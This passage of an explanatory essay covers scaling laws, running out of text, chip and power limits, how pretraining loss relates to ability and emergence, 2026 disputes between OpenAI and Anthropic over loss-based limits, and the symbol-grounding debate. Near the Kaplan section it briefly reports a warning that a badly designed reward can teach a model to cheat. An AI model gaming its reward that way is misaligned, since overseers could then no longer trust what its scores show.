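If the number of pieces a model can learn grows in proportion to its number of parameters, the theory gives the N term in Hoffmann's formula. With α = 0.34, a model ten times larger learns ten times as many pieces, but this part of its loss only falls to 46% of the smaller model's, because the new pieces are rarely needed. So on this theory, a small improvement in average loss can reflect a large amount of learning.

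The theory also predicts that if a model must see a piece a certain number of times in its training data before learning it, β should equal α/(1+α), or about 0.25. The original constants put β at 0.28, which is close, but the corrected ones put it at 0.37. Michaud and colleagues did get the expected curves on artificial tasks they had built out of separate skills, but the pieces that make up language aren't known in advance.

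### Has scale driven the progress?

Models can improve because developers use more compute or because they get more out of it. Researchers combine the two as *effective compute*, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had been growing four to five times a year. Genewein and colleagues' estimate for efficiency, mentioned earlier, was about threefold a year. Because the two multiply, their shares are best compared as logarithms. On these figures, compute accounts for a little under 60% of the growth in effective compute, and efficiency for the rest.

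"Efficiency" covers better training data as well as better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the two separately for 2019 to 2025. For each year, they took a public collection of text and a published recipe for building and training a model, starting with GPT-2's. They then trained models using combinations of recipe and text from different years, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They couldn't compare the models by loss, because loss depends on the text. Six years of better data gave the same improvement as 12.0 times the compute, while better recipes gave the same improvement as 3.7 times the compute.

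In 2019 the training text was about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 it came from scrapes of the whole web, from which a trained program had picked the pages most likely to improve a model.

The biggest limitation of the result is its scale, since 10¹⁹ FLOP is about a thirty-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Patel and Han point out that a small model has limited capacity and so benefits a lot from carefully selected data, while a large one may be able to learn from almost any data. They also doubt that better training recipes were mainly meant to save compute. Many of these recipes kept large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, a benefit that experiments on small models can't measure.

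The totals show a sign of this. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44 times over six years, while threefold a year would come to about 730 times. A likely reason for the gap is that some innovations help mainly at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found something similar in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier researchers had attributed a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to better algorithms, but using small-scale experiments and published estimates, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold. Most of what they could account for at large scale came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the previous design, the LSTM, grew with compute. In this case a new design made the curve steeper, contrary to what Hestness and colleagues had seen.

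It is hard to divide the credit between better algorithms and more compute when an innovation saves no compute on a small model but a great deal on a large one, because the saving requires both the idea and the scale. If the number of chips stopped growing, some of the gains from better algorithms would stop too.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that argument but thinks the effect is small. He asks whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress faster and faster with a fixed stock of chips. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. On the old budget, they might be 2.5 times as efficient. The difference is modest because compute has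 only tripled between the two measurements. This seems right for companies that measure their progress at least once a year, but it rests on a guess about how they measure it, and Davidson asks them to publish the figures.

### An acceleration without faster growth in compute

The most direct recent evidence on what drives progress comes from a study of one company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. It published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

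According to quotations in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. They include several unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from staff using AI in their research, mostly as an assistant.

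After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did unexpectedly well, an outside analysis, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that the cause might be an unusually large increase in training compute that could not last. METR's contrary conclusion deserves more weight because METR had the company's own compute figures.

Compute still mattered and kept growing, and progress sped up on top of that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, works out what this implies for methods. If half of past growth in effective compute came from compute and half from better methods, then doubling the growth rate while compute grows as before requires methods to improve three times as fast. If methods contributed two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers must speed up even more, because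 they spend part of their time waiting for experiments, which need chips. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes their labour about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff put it at 12 times in informal polls, but METR considered those very weak evidence.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the 1.9 figure. The index is made of tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement. Infobae also reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. That may well be true, but the removal means nobody outside can check whether AI caused the speed-up, which is the most important step in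 the argument.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stronger claim that Anthropic has since made. In a stock-market filing of 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

An earlier acceleration probably had a different cause, the arrival of *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures and no acceleration on a fourth, with reasoning models as the best explanation. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. But several things changed within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute spent on each answer, and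 the analysis can't separate their effects.

All this counts against the boldest version of the scaling hypothesis, in which larger pretraining runs are enough, but it fits the moderate version well. Progress has depended on steady engineering as well as growing compute, and a fair amount of that engineering only works with that much compute.

### Running out of text

*Will We Run Out of Data?*, by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, is the best-known forecast of when developers will run out of human-written text. The 2024 version estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for using the same text more than once. If the trends of the time continued, developers would be training models on all of it between 2026 and 2032. The first version, in 2022, predicted that high-quality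 text would run out before 2026, but ordinary web pages turned out to be good enough once developers filtered them well.

The forecast period has begun, but developers have published too little to settle whether the forecast was right. In 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 but far below the central estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI don't disclose their totals. METR saw no sign that data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, having changed its mind about such bottlenecks several times during the study.

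If text ran out and D stayed at 300 trillion tokens, the data penalty in Hoffmann's formula would be 0.036 on the original constants, so even an infinitely large model could not get its loss below about 1.73. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above the floor, and such a model would close about 85% of that gap. The formula may well not hold that far out, but if it does, the stock of text is enough for most of the possible reduction in loss. Running out of text is a more serious problem if valuable abilities depend on the last few hundredths.

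Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training a model on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training it on fresh text. After that, each further pass helped less, and eventually more passes added nothing. Patel and Han note that a developer who keeps only the best text will have to repeat it dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

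The other way to get more text is to have models write it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Nature* that when each generation of models learned mainly from the previous generation's output, rare words and facts disappeared first and the text eventually turned to nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that this collapse didn't happen when synthetic text was added to the human text instead of replacing it, which is closer to what developers do.

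In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a careful form of synthetic data for its model Kimi K2, using a model to rewrite the same passages in different words. Training ten times on the original text gave an accuracy of about 24% on a test of factual recall, while training once on each of ten rewritten versions gave about 29%. The rewriting added no facts, so the improvement came from learning more of the facts already in the text. For mathematics and programming, synthetic data can add something new, because software can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Most of what people write about can't be checked this way. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they regard its value as the crucial open question for pretraining.

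### Chips, power and money

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that physical limits would probably allow a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. Electricity was the tightest limit. Chip production would allow a run several times larger, with about 100 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. The main concerns about chip production were the supply of fast memory and packaging capacity.

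Such a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would need about 800 trillion tokens of text at 20 tokens per parameter, well over twice the central estimate of the stock of human-written text. Developers of widely used models also tend to train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Text could therefore run short before power does, unless repeated and synthetic data, or images and video, fill the gap.

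Estimates of the power needed for training have since grown. In *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute expected the largest single training runs to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but they still need power stations and grid connections, which usually take years to build.

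Cost could also stop scaling. Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and they expected it to pass a billion dollars by 2027. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it takes about three years to grow a hundredfold, which is the increase needed to halve the distance to the floor by scale alone. Costs would grow about fourteenfold in that time, so each halving would cost about fourteen times as much as the one before. Investors will only keep funding this if the models bring in far more revenue each time. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the 2030 run would require developers to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

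There is little sign so far that any of this has stopped progress, although *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that the price of compute might be rising. METR found no evidence that a shortage of chips for training or experiments would be a significant obstacle at Anthropic in the following year but, as with data, it was not confident in this finding.

People could also decide to stop or slow down. In 2026, after AI agents carried out several hacking attacks, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on all the leading laboratories to slow their models' development. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR estimated that, as of that October, Anthropic's pace was still about twice the old one.

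## Why would better prediction bring general ability, and does it?

Developers spend money on lowering a language model's loss because they expect the best predictors to be the most capable models too. The main argument for expecting this comes from the mathematics of data compression.

### Prediction is compression

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out the minimum number of bits (zeros and ones) a message needs. If the sender and receiver have the same predictor, and it gives the next symbol a probability p, the best possible code uses log₂(1/p) bits for that symbol. That is one bit when p is 1/2 and three bits when p is 1/8.

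A hypothetical machine prints a long string of the letters A, B, C and D. Half are A, a quarter are B, an eighth are C and an eighth are D. The table compares a good predictor, whose probabilities match these shares, with one that gives all four letters equal probability and one that assigns the shares in reverse order.

| Letter | Share of the string | Bits, good predictor | Bits, equal probabilities | Bits, shares backwards |
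|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average per letter | | 1.75 | 2 | 2.625 |

A thousand letters take 1,750 bits with the good predictor and 2,625 with the worst one. The averages in the bottom row are losses measured in bits, so lowering a model's loss on a text is the same task as finding a shorter encoding of it. Language-model researchers use natural logarithms, and dividing their losses by 0.693 converts them to bits.

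Now suppose the string is ABACABAD, repeated forever. Each letter's share is the same as before, so the good predictor still uses 1.75 bits per letter. A predictor that has found the cycle needs a few bits to find its place in it, and then almost none. To compress data as far as possible, you have to find whatever regular process produced it.

### From compression to ability

The text that language models train on reflects both the people who wrote it and the world they wrote about. In 1951 Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a passage and estimated from their guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the figure would be 4.75. Shannon's estimate is lower because readers can use what they know about spelling, grammar and the subject to predict the next letter.

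A good predictor of everything on the web would need to know a great deal. Some pages contain sums, for example, and there are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers. A model that memorised the answers would use many parameters on something that rarely comes up, whereas the rule for addition is short and predicts every answer. The same goes for chess games, legal judgments and repairs to faulty programs. Branwen expected scale to produce general abilities because they are the most compact way to predict so much varied text.

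The argument depends on the model being too small to memorise its training text, and a rough calculation suggests it usually is. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 0.14 terabytes at two bytes each, while its 1.4 trillion training tokens take up about 5.6 terabytes at four bytes each. With a loss of 1.94, or 2.8 bits per token, the text compresses to about 0.49 terabytes. The model and the compressed text together would take up about a ninth of the original space, whereas an ordinary zip program might reduce the text to a third of its size.

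Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A person can multiply two large primes and publish the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factorise it, which is far harder than multiplying. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, used this kind of example in 2023 to argue that a system trained on human writing isn't inherently limited to human ability. But no practical model will learn to factorise very large numbers, so some of the remaining loss comes from patterns that are too hard to find.

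### The ideal predictor

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described what a perfect predictor would do. His method, Solomonoff induction, treats every process that a computer could simulate as a possible source of the data, and gives more weight to those with short descriptions:

$$M(x)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

Here x is the data so far, μ is a possible process, and μ(x) is the probability that this process would produce x. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the process, as in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. To predict the next symbol, you compare the value of M for each possible continuation. Processes that predicted the earlier data badly have almost no influence, and among those that predicted it equally well, the simplest have the most. "Repeat ABACABAD" is a very short program, so it would soon dominate the sum.

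The method comes with a strong guarantee, which takes one line to prove. Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so M(x) is at least as large as the term for the true process. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2\frac{1}{M(x)}\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{\mu(x)}+K(\mu)$$

If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the ideal predictor needs at most 1,000 more bits to encode the data than a predictor that started with the true process. This limit covers the whole dataset, however large it is.

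No program can compute M, because that would require knowing which programs never finish running. Solomonoff's guarantee also doesn't apply to a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers and can only reach solutions in training through small adjustments. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) trained transformers and other networks on the output of randomly generated programs, and the larger networks got better at predicting it. This result is encouraging but limited, because the programs were tiny.

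An imperfect predictor can also lower its loss a lot without finding the rule. In the string ABACABAD, a predictor that uses only the letter frequencies needs an average of 1.75 bits per letter. If it also learns that every other letter is A, it needs no bits for the As and an average of 1.5 for each of the other letters, or 0.75 overall. This cuts its loss by more than half, but it still can't predict when the next D will come.

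Even a perfect predictor would not act by itself. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which gets the highest possible score on his and Legg's measure of intelligence, combines Solomonoff's predictor with a planner that searches for the actions leading to the most reward. The prediction argument covers only the predictor.

### Early tests

Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested the link directly in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). They used Chinchilla, which had been trained mainly on text, to compress small pieces of photographs and speech recordings. It reduced the images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format. It reduced the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a standard audio format. Chinchilla's parameters stayed fixed, so it must have picked up the patterns in each sample while processing it.

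These percentages leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the test data came to about one gigabyte per type, so using it this way would be impractical. The result is still relevant to the argument because training on text produced a predictor that could adapt to very different data.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues tested whether language models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. They took about 30 public models from different developers and measured how well each compressed recent text that it was unlikely to have trained on. They counted bits per character rather than per token because different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics rose almost linearly as compression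 improved, with a correlation of around 0.95.

A correlation this strong is good evidence for the argument, at least for base models, which have had little training beyond pretraining. But nearly all the models were transformers trained on similar mixtures of text, and developers who are good at lowering loss are probably good at other things too. Hong Liu and colleagues (2022) instead compared models with the same loss, using simplified artificial languages. Larger models, and models trained for longer after the loss stopped falling, learned later tasks better.

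Buck Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) gave people the same next-token prediction task as language models, and the people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3 that could barely hold a conversation. If prediction is measured by average loss, this refutes Branwen's argument that a model which predicts as well as a person must understand what the person understands. People have never practised guessing tokens, and much of the score depends on things like knowing which of several common words is slightly more frequent.

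### What an average can hide

The gap between people and GPT-3 is possible because average loss counts every token equally. Suppose a passage of 1,000 tokens contains the answers to ten calculations, each one token long. If a model raises its probability for each of those answers from 10% to 90% and nothing else changes, it goes from getting nearly all of them wrong to getting nearly all of them right, but its average loss falls by only 0.022. Another model could get about the same reduction by raising its probabilities for the other 990 tokens from 40% to 41%, for example, and still get nearly every calculation wrong.

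Lizhe Fang and colleagues (2024) found this problem in tests on long documents, where a model's average loss was a poor guide to how well it answered questions about the text. When they counted only the tokens that depended on distant parts of the document, the correlation between loss and test scores was −0.96. The general argument still holds, because a model that keeps lowering its loss must eventually get better at predicting the hard tokens as well, but you can't tell from its average loss when it has done so.

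### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Jason Wei and colleagues reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that dozens of abilities had not improved smoothly as models were scaled up, so a smooth fall in loss may not bring a smooth improvement in abilities. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then the scores jumped.

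Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model has the same chance of getting each digit right.

| Chance for each digit | Loss per digit | Digits right on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
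| 60% | 0.51 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The number of correct digits rises steadily. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is the chance of getting each digit right, raised to the tenth power. That stays near zero over most of the range and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, the scores in the first two or three rows could easily all be zero.

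Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic became smooth curves when they measured how far its answers were from the right ones. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other requiring the right choice from several options. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly.

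For users, though, an all-or-nothing score is often the right one. A bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits correct goes to the wrong account. So the jump in usefulness can be real even when the underlying progress was gradual. Schaeffer's point is useful in practice because a developer who finds the right gradual measure can forecast the jump. OpenAI had some success with this before it released GPT-4, predicting the model's performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

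Scoring doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same text and tested them at many points during training. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. They did no better than chance on a broad exam and on school mathematics until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The threshold remained when scoring gave partial credit for putting more probability on the right answer. The 2.2 figure applies only to their text and tokenizer, but the study is the best experimental support for the idea that some abilities appear only once loss is low enough.

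Later work complicates this picture. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% passes if the three wrong ones get 20% each, but fails if one of them gets 45%. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that briefly training small models on a task made the jump in performance appear at a smaller size. This let them predict where larger models would improve, but only for models trained with up to about four times the compute. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting numbers. Some copies learned a task while others of the same size didn't, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with size. If you train just one model of each size, as developers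 of large models do, this gradual rise can look like a sudden jump.

Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) reviewed published attempts to predict test scores from loss and found a good, simple fit in only 39% of cases. Forecasts of loss are much more dependable than forecasts of what a model will be able to do.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

Developers of the leading models have usually kept the models' losses secret. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI measured them on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, which is partly why the figures are so much lower than Chinchilla's.

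GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could converse fluently. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 produced results that Pachocki called "groundbreaking". If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric average probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

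Pachocki treats such loss values as thresholds at which new abilities emerge. He expects more abilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. One advantage of using loss is that developers can keep measuring it in the same way as models improve, whereas the benchmarks of GPT-2's time were largely useless by GPT-4.

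The thresholds are more convincing in hindsight than they are useful for prediction. Pachocki himself says nobody could have known that these abilities would appear at these values. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, asks how much of the connection exists only because everything about the models improves over time. The models' release dates would also correlate with their abilities. Du's experiments support thresholds in general, but they give no reason to choose 0.76 or 0.68 in particular.

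Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his own measure:

- Developers use different test data and different mixtures of training text, so their losses are hard to compare.
- Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made outside pretraining. When a model reasons step by step, it can do far more, but its loss stays the same.
- Nobody knows the floor. Near it, a small fall in loss could mean a large gain in ability.

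### A sudden fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026, the same amount as in the example of the ten calculations, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss would take about five or six months to fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's next window, rather than around three years at the old rate. But the steeper line is based on less than a year of models.

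Slow progress beforehand also explains much of the large ratio. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, the codename for a model from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research. On this view, accumulated improvements arrived together, and the company then used chips it already had to train bigger models in quick succession.

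Pachocki similarly attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI doing the work, although he says AI has made real contributions to the design of the latest models. The curve is therefore weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. It is better evidence that many people were wrong to assume, during the flat years, that pretraining had reached a limit.

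The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but he accepts that the sample of code is small. The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could also have introduced error, if OpenAI didn't correct for it. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to about 0.96 on the new scale. Some of the flat stretch would then be steady progress, and the acceleration would look less dramatic. But a single change in 2024 could not have caused the fall in 2026.

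The newer models' training data might also have included code similar to the test sample. As a partial check, Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, tested on the same code with the same tokenizer, had a loss of 0.819, which Microsoft says is close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Assuming that Microsoft didn't train on OpenAI's code, a model can reach a low loss on this sample without having seen OpenAI's other software. For comparisons between companies with different tokenizers, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests bits per byte, which is similar to the bits per character that Huang and colleagues used.

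### Anthropic's reply

In response, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it is a poor basis for a limit.

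His main evidence is a set of OpenAI models whose losses and abilities don't match. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the figures, with ability measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Most of the advantage that OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, had over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

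The table also contains some support for Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, so comparing them is fairer, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored 10 points higher. Some of that gain could come from better post-training, since GPT-4.5 was also newer. However, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss.

Training compute can be misleading in the same way. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on further training a smaller model. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many with far less.

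The wider trend is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. That date falls in the middle of the period when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. WeirdML V2, which showed no acceleration, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't concentrated on that kind of task. If so, the faster progress of those years came mainly from training models to do more with what they had already learned in pretraining.

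A capability score is also an average. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra led with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Lee splits the scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. OpenAI chooses to measure loss on code, but its model's clearest lead was in mathematics.

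Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. He would rather combine tests of finished models with outside audits and direct measurements of how much AI is speeding up research. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements" besides loss, so they disagree mainly about how much weight a limit should put on loss, rather than about what it measures.

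If two base models have similar designs and get the same further training, the one with the lower loss on the same text will very probably be better at most things. But loss doesn't predict which new tasks it will be able to do, and when the further training differs, the model with the lower loss can be the less capable one. GPT-4.5 is therefore a problem for the boldest version of the scaling hypothesis, since o1 outperformed it despite having a weaker base model. The moderate version fits these results better, because it always included both better prediction and further training.

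## Do the learned numbers represent the world, or only the text about it?

The case for prediction assumes that a model must capture whatever process produced its data. For text, that process is people writing, mostly about the world. An old objection in philosophy and linguistics is that no system can learn to represent the world from writing alone, however well it predicts the writing.

### The octopus and the parrot

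In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never reaches what the characters refer to. Harnad thought some symbols must get their meaning through the senses, and that others can then be defined by combining those. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

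Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It can keep up small talk. Then a bear attacks the islander, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it has no way to connect the words with real bears and sticks.

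The argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between an expression and something outside language. For Bender and Koller, this is what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about the world.
2. Training gives a language model only form, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file.
3. Nobody could work out the relation from form alone, however clever they were.

It follows that a language model trained only on text can't learn meaning. Bakshi adds the legal worry that an agent whose symbols aren't connected to the shared world could not be a witness or a party to a contract.

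Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question and got no usable advice. Today's chatbots answer it easily, since their training text includes plenty about bears. That weakens the octopus thought experiment as a prediction of what models can answer, but the argument doesn't depend on a model failing any particular question.

Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the idea its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Most of the paper concerns other problems with large models, such as their energy use and the prejudices in web text. But it also describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to their probabilities, without any reference to meaning. The paper argues that the result seems coherent because readers are used to there being a person behind the words.

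### Which premise is wrong?

In *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept gets its meaning from its role, meaning its relations to other concepts, and they reject the premise that meaning lies outside language. In chess, for example, a piece is a bishop because of where it starts and how it moves, and you could play a whole game without any physical pieces. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, you can't tell whether a model has meanings from the fact that it was trained on text. You have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Their view seems less convincing for words that name sensations, such as "itchy".

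Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière accept that meaning needs a connection to the world, but in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) they argue that text can provide one. For a model's vector to be about a thing, they say, it must carry information about that thing, and training must have favoured it for carrying that information. Text can supply the information, since people wrote much of it in response to what they saw. Training a model to predict the next token may favour only what helps predict text. But when human raters reward a model for true answers, training favours internal states that track the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think that models trained on human feedback are the best candidates for grounding.

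The simplest reply is that many models now learn from images and sound as well as text, and RT-2 also learned from robot movements. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover such models, because it is limited to systems trained on form alone. Mollo and Millière give this reply less weight, because a model receives a camera feed as just another stream of numbers. In their view, senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

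Critics still make the original argument. Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, call the lack of grounding a limit of the architecture that adding parameters can't remove, though they assert this more than they argue for it. Whether they are right depends partly on what training puts into the vectors, which researchers can examine.

### A board that nobody described

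Kenneth Li and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's discs by trapping them in a line. They didn't give the model the board or the rules. After the model had trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a new model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still played those games almost without error.

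They then looked for the board inside the network using *probes*. A probe is a small separate model trained to read some fact from a network's internal vectors. Researchers collect the vectors for many inputs where they already know the fact, fit the probe to some of them and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by a fitted weight and adds up the results.

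Li and colleagues used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong, compared with 26.2% when the network had random parameters. A probe can therefore get about three squares in four right even when the network has learned nothing.

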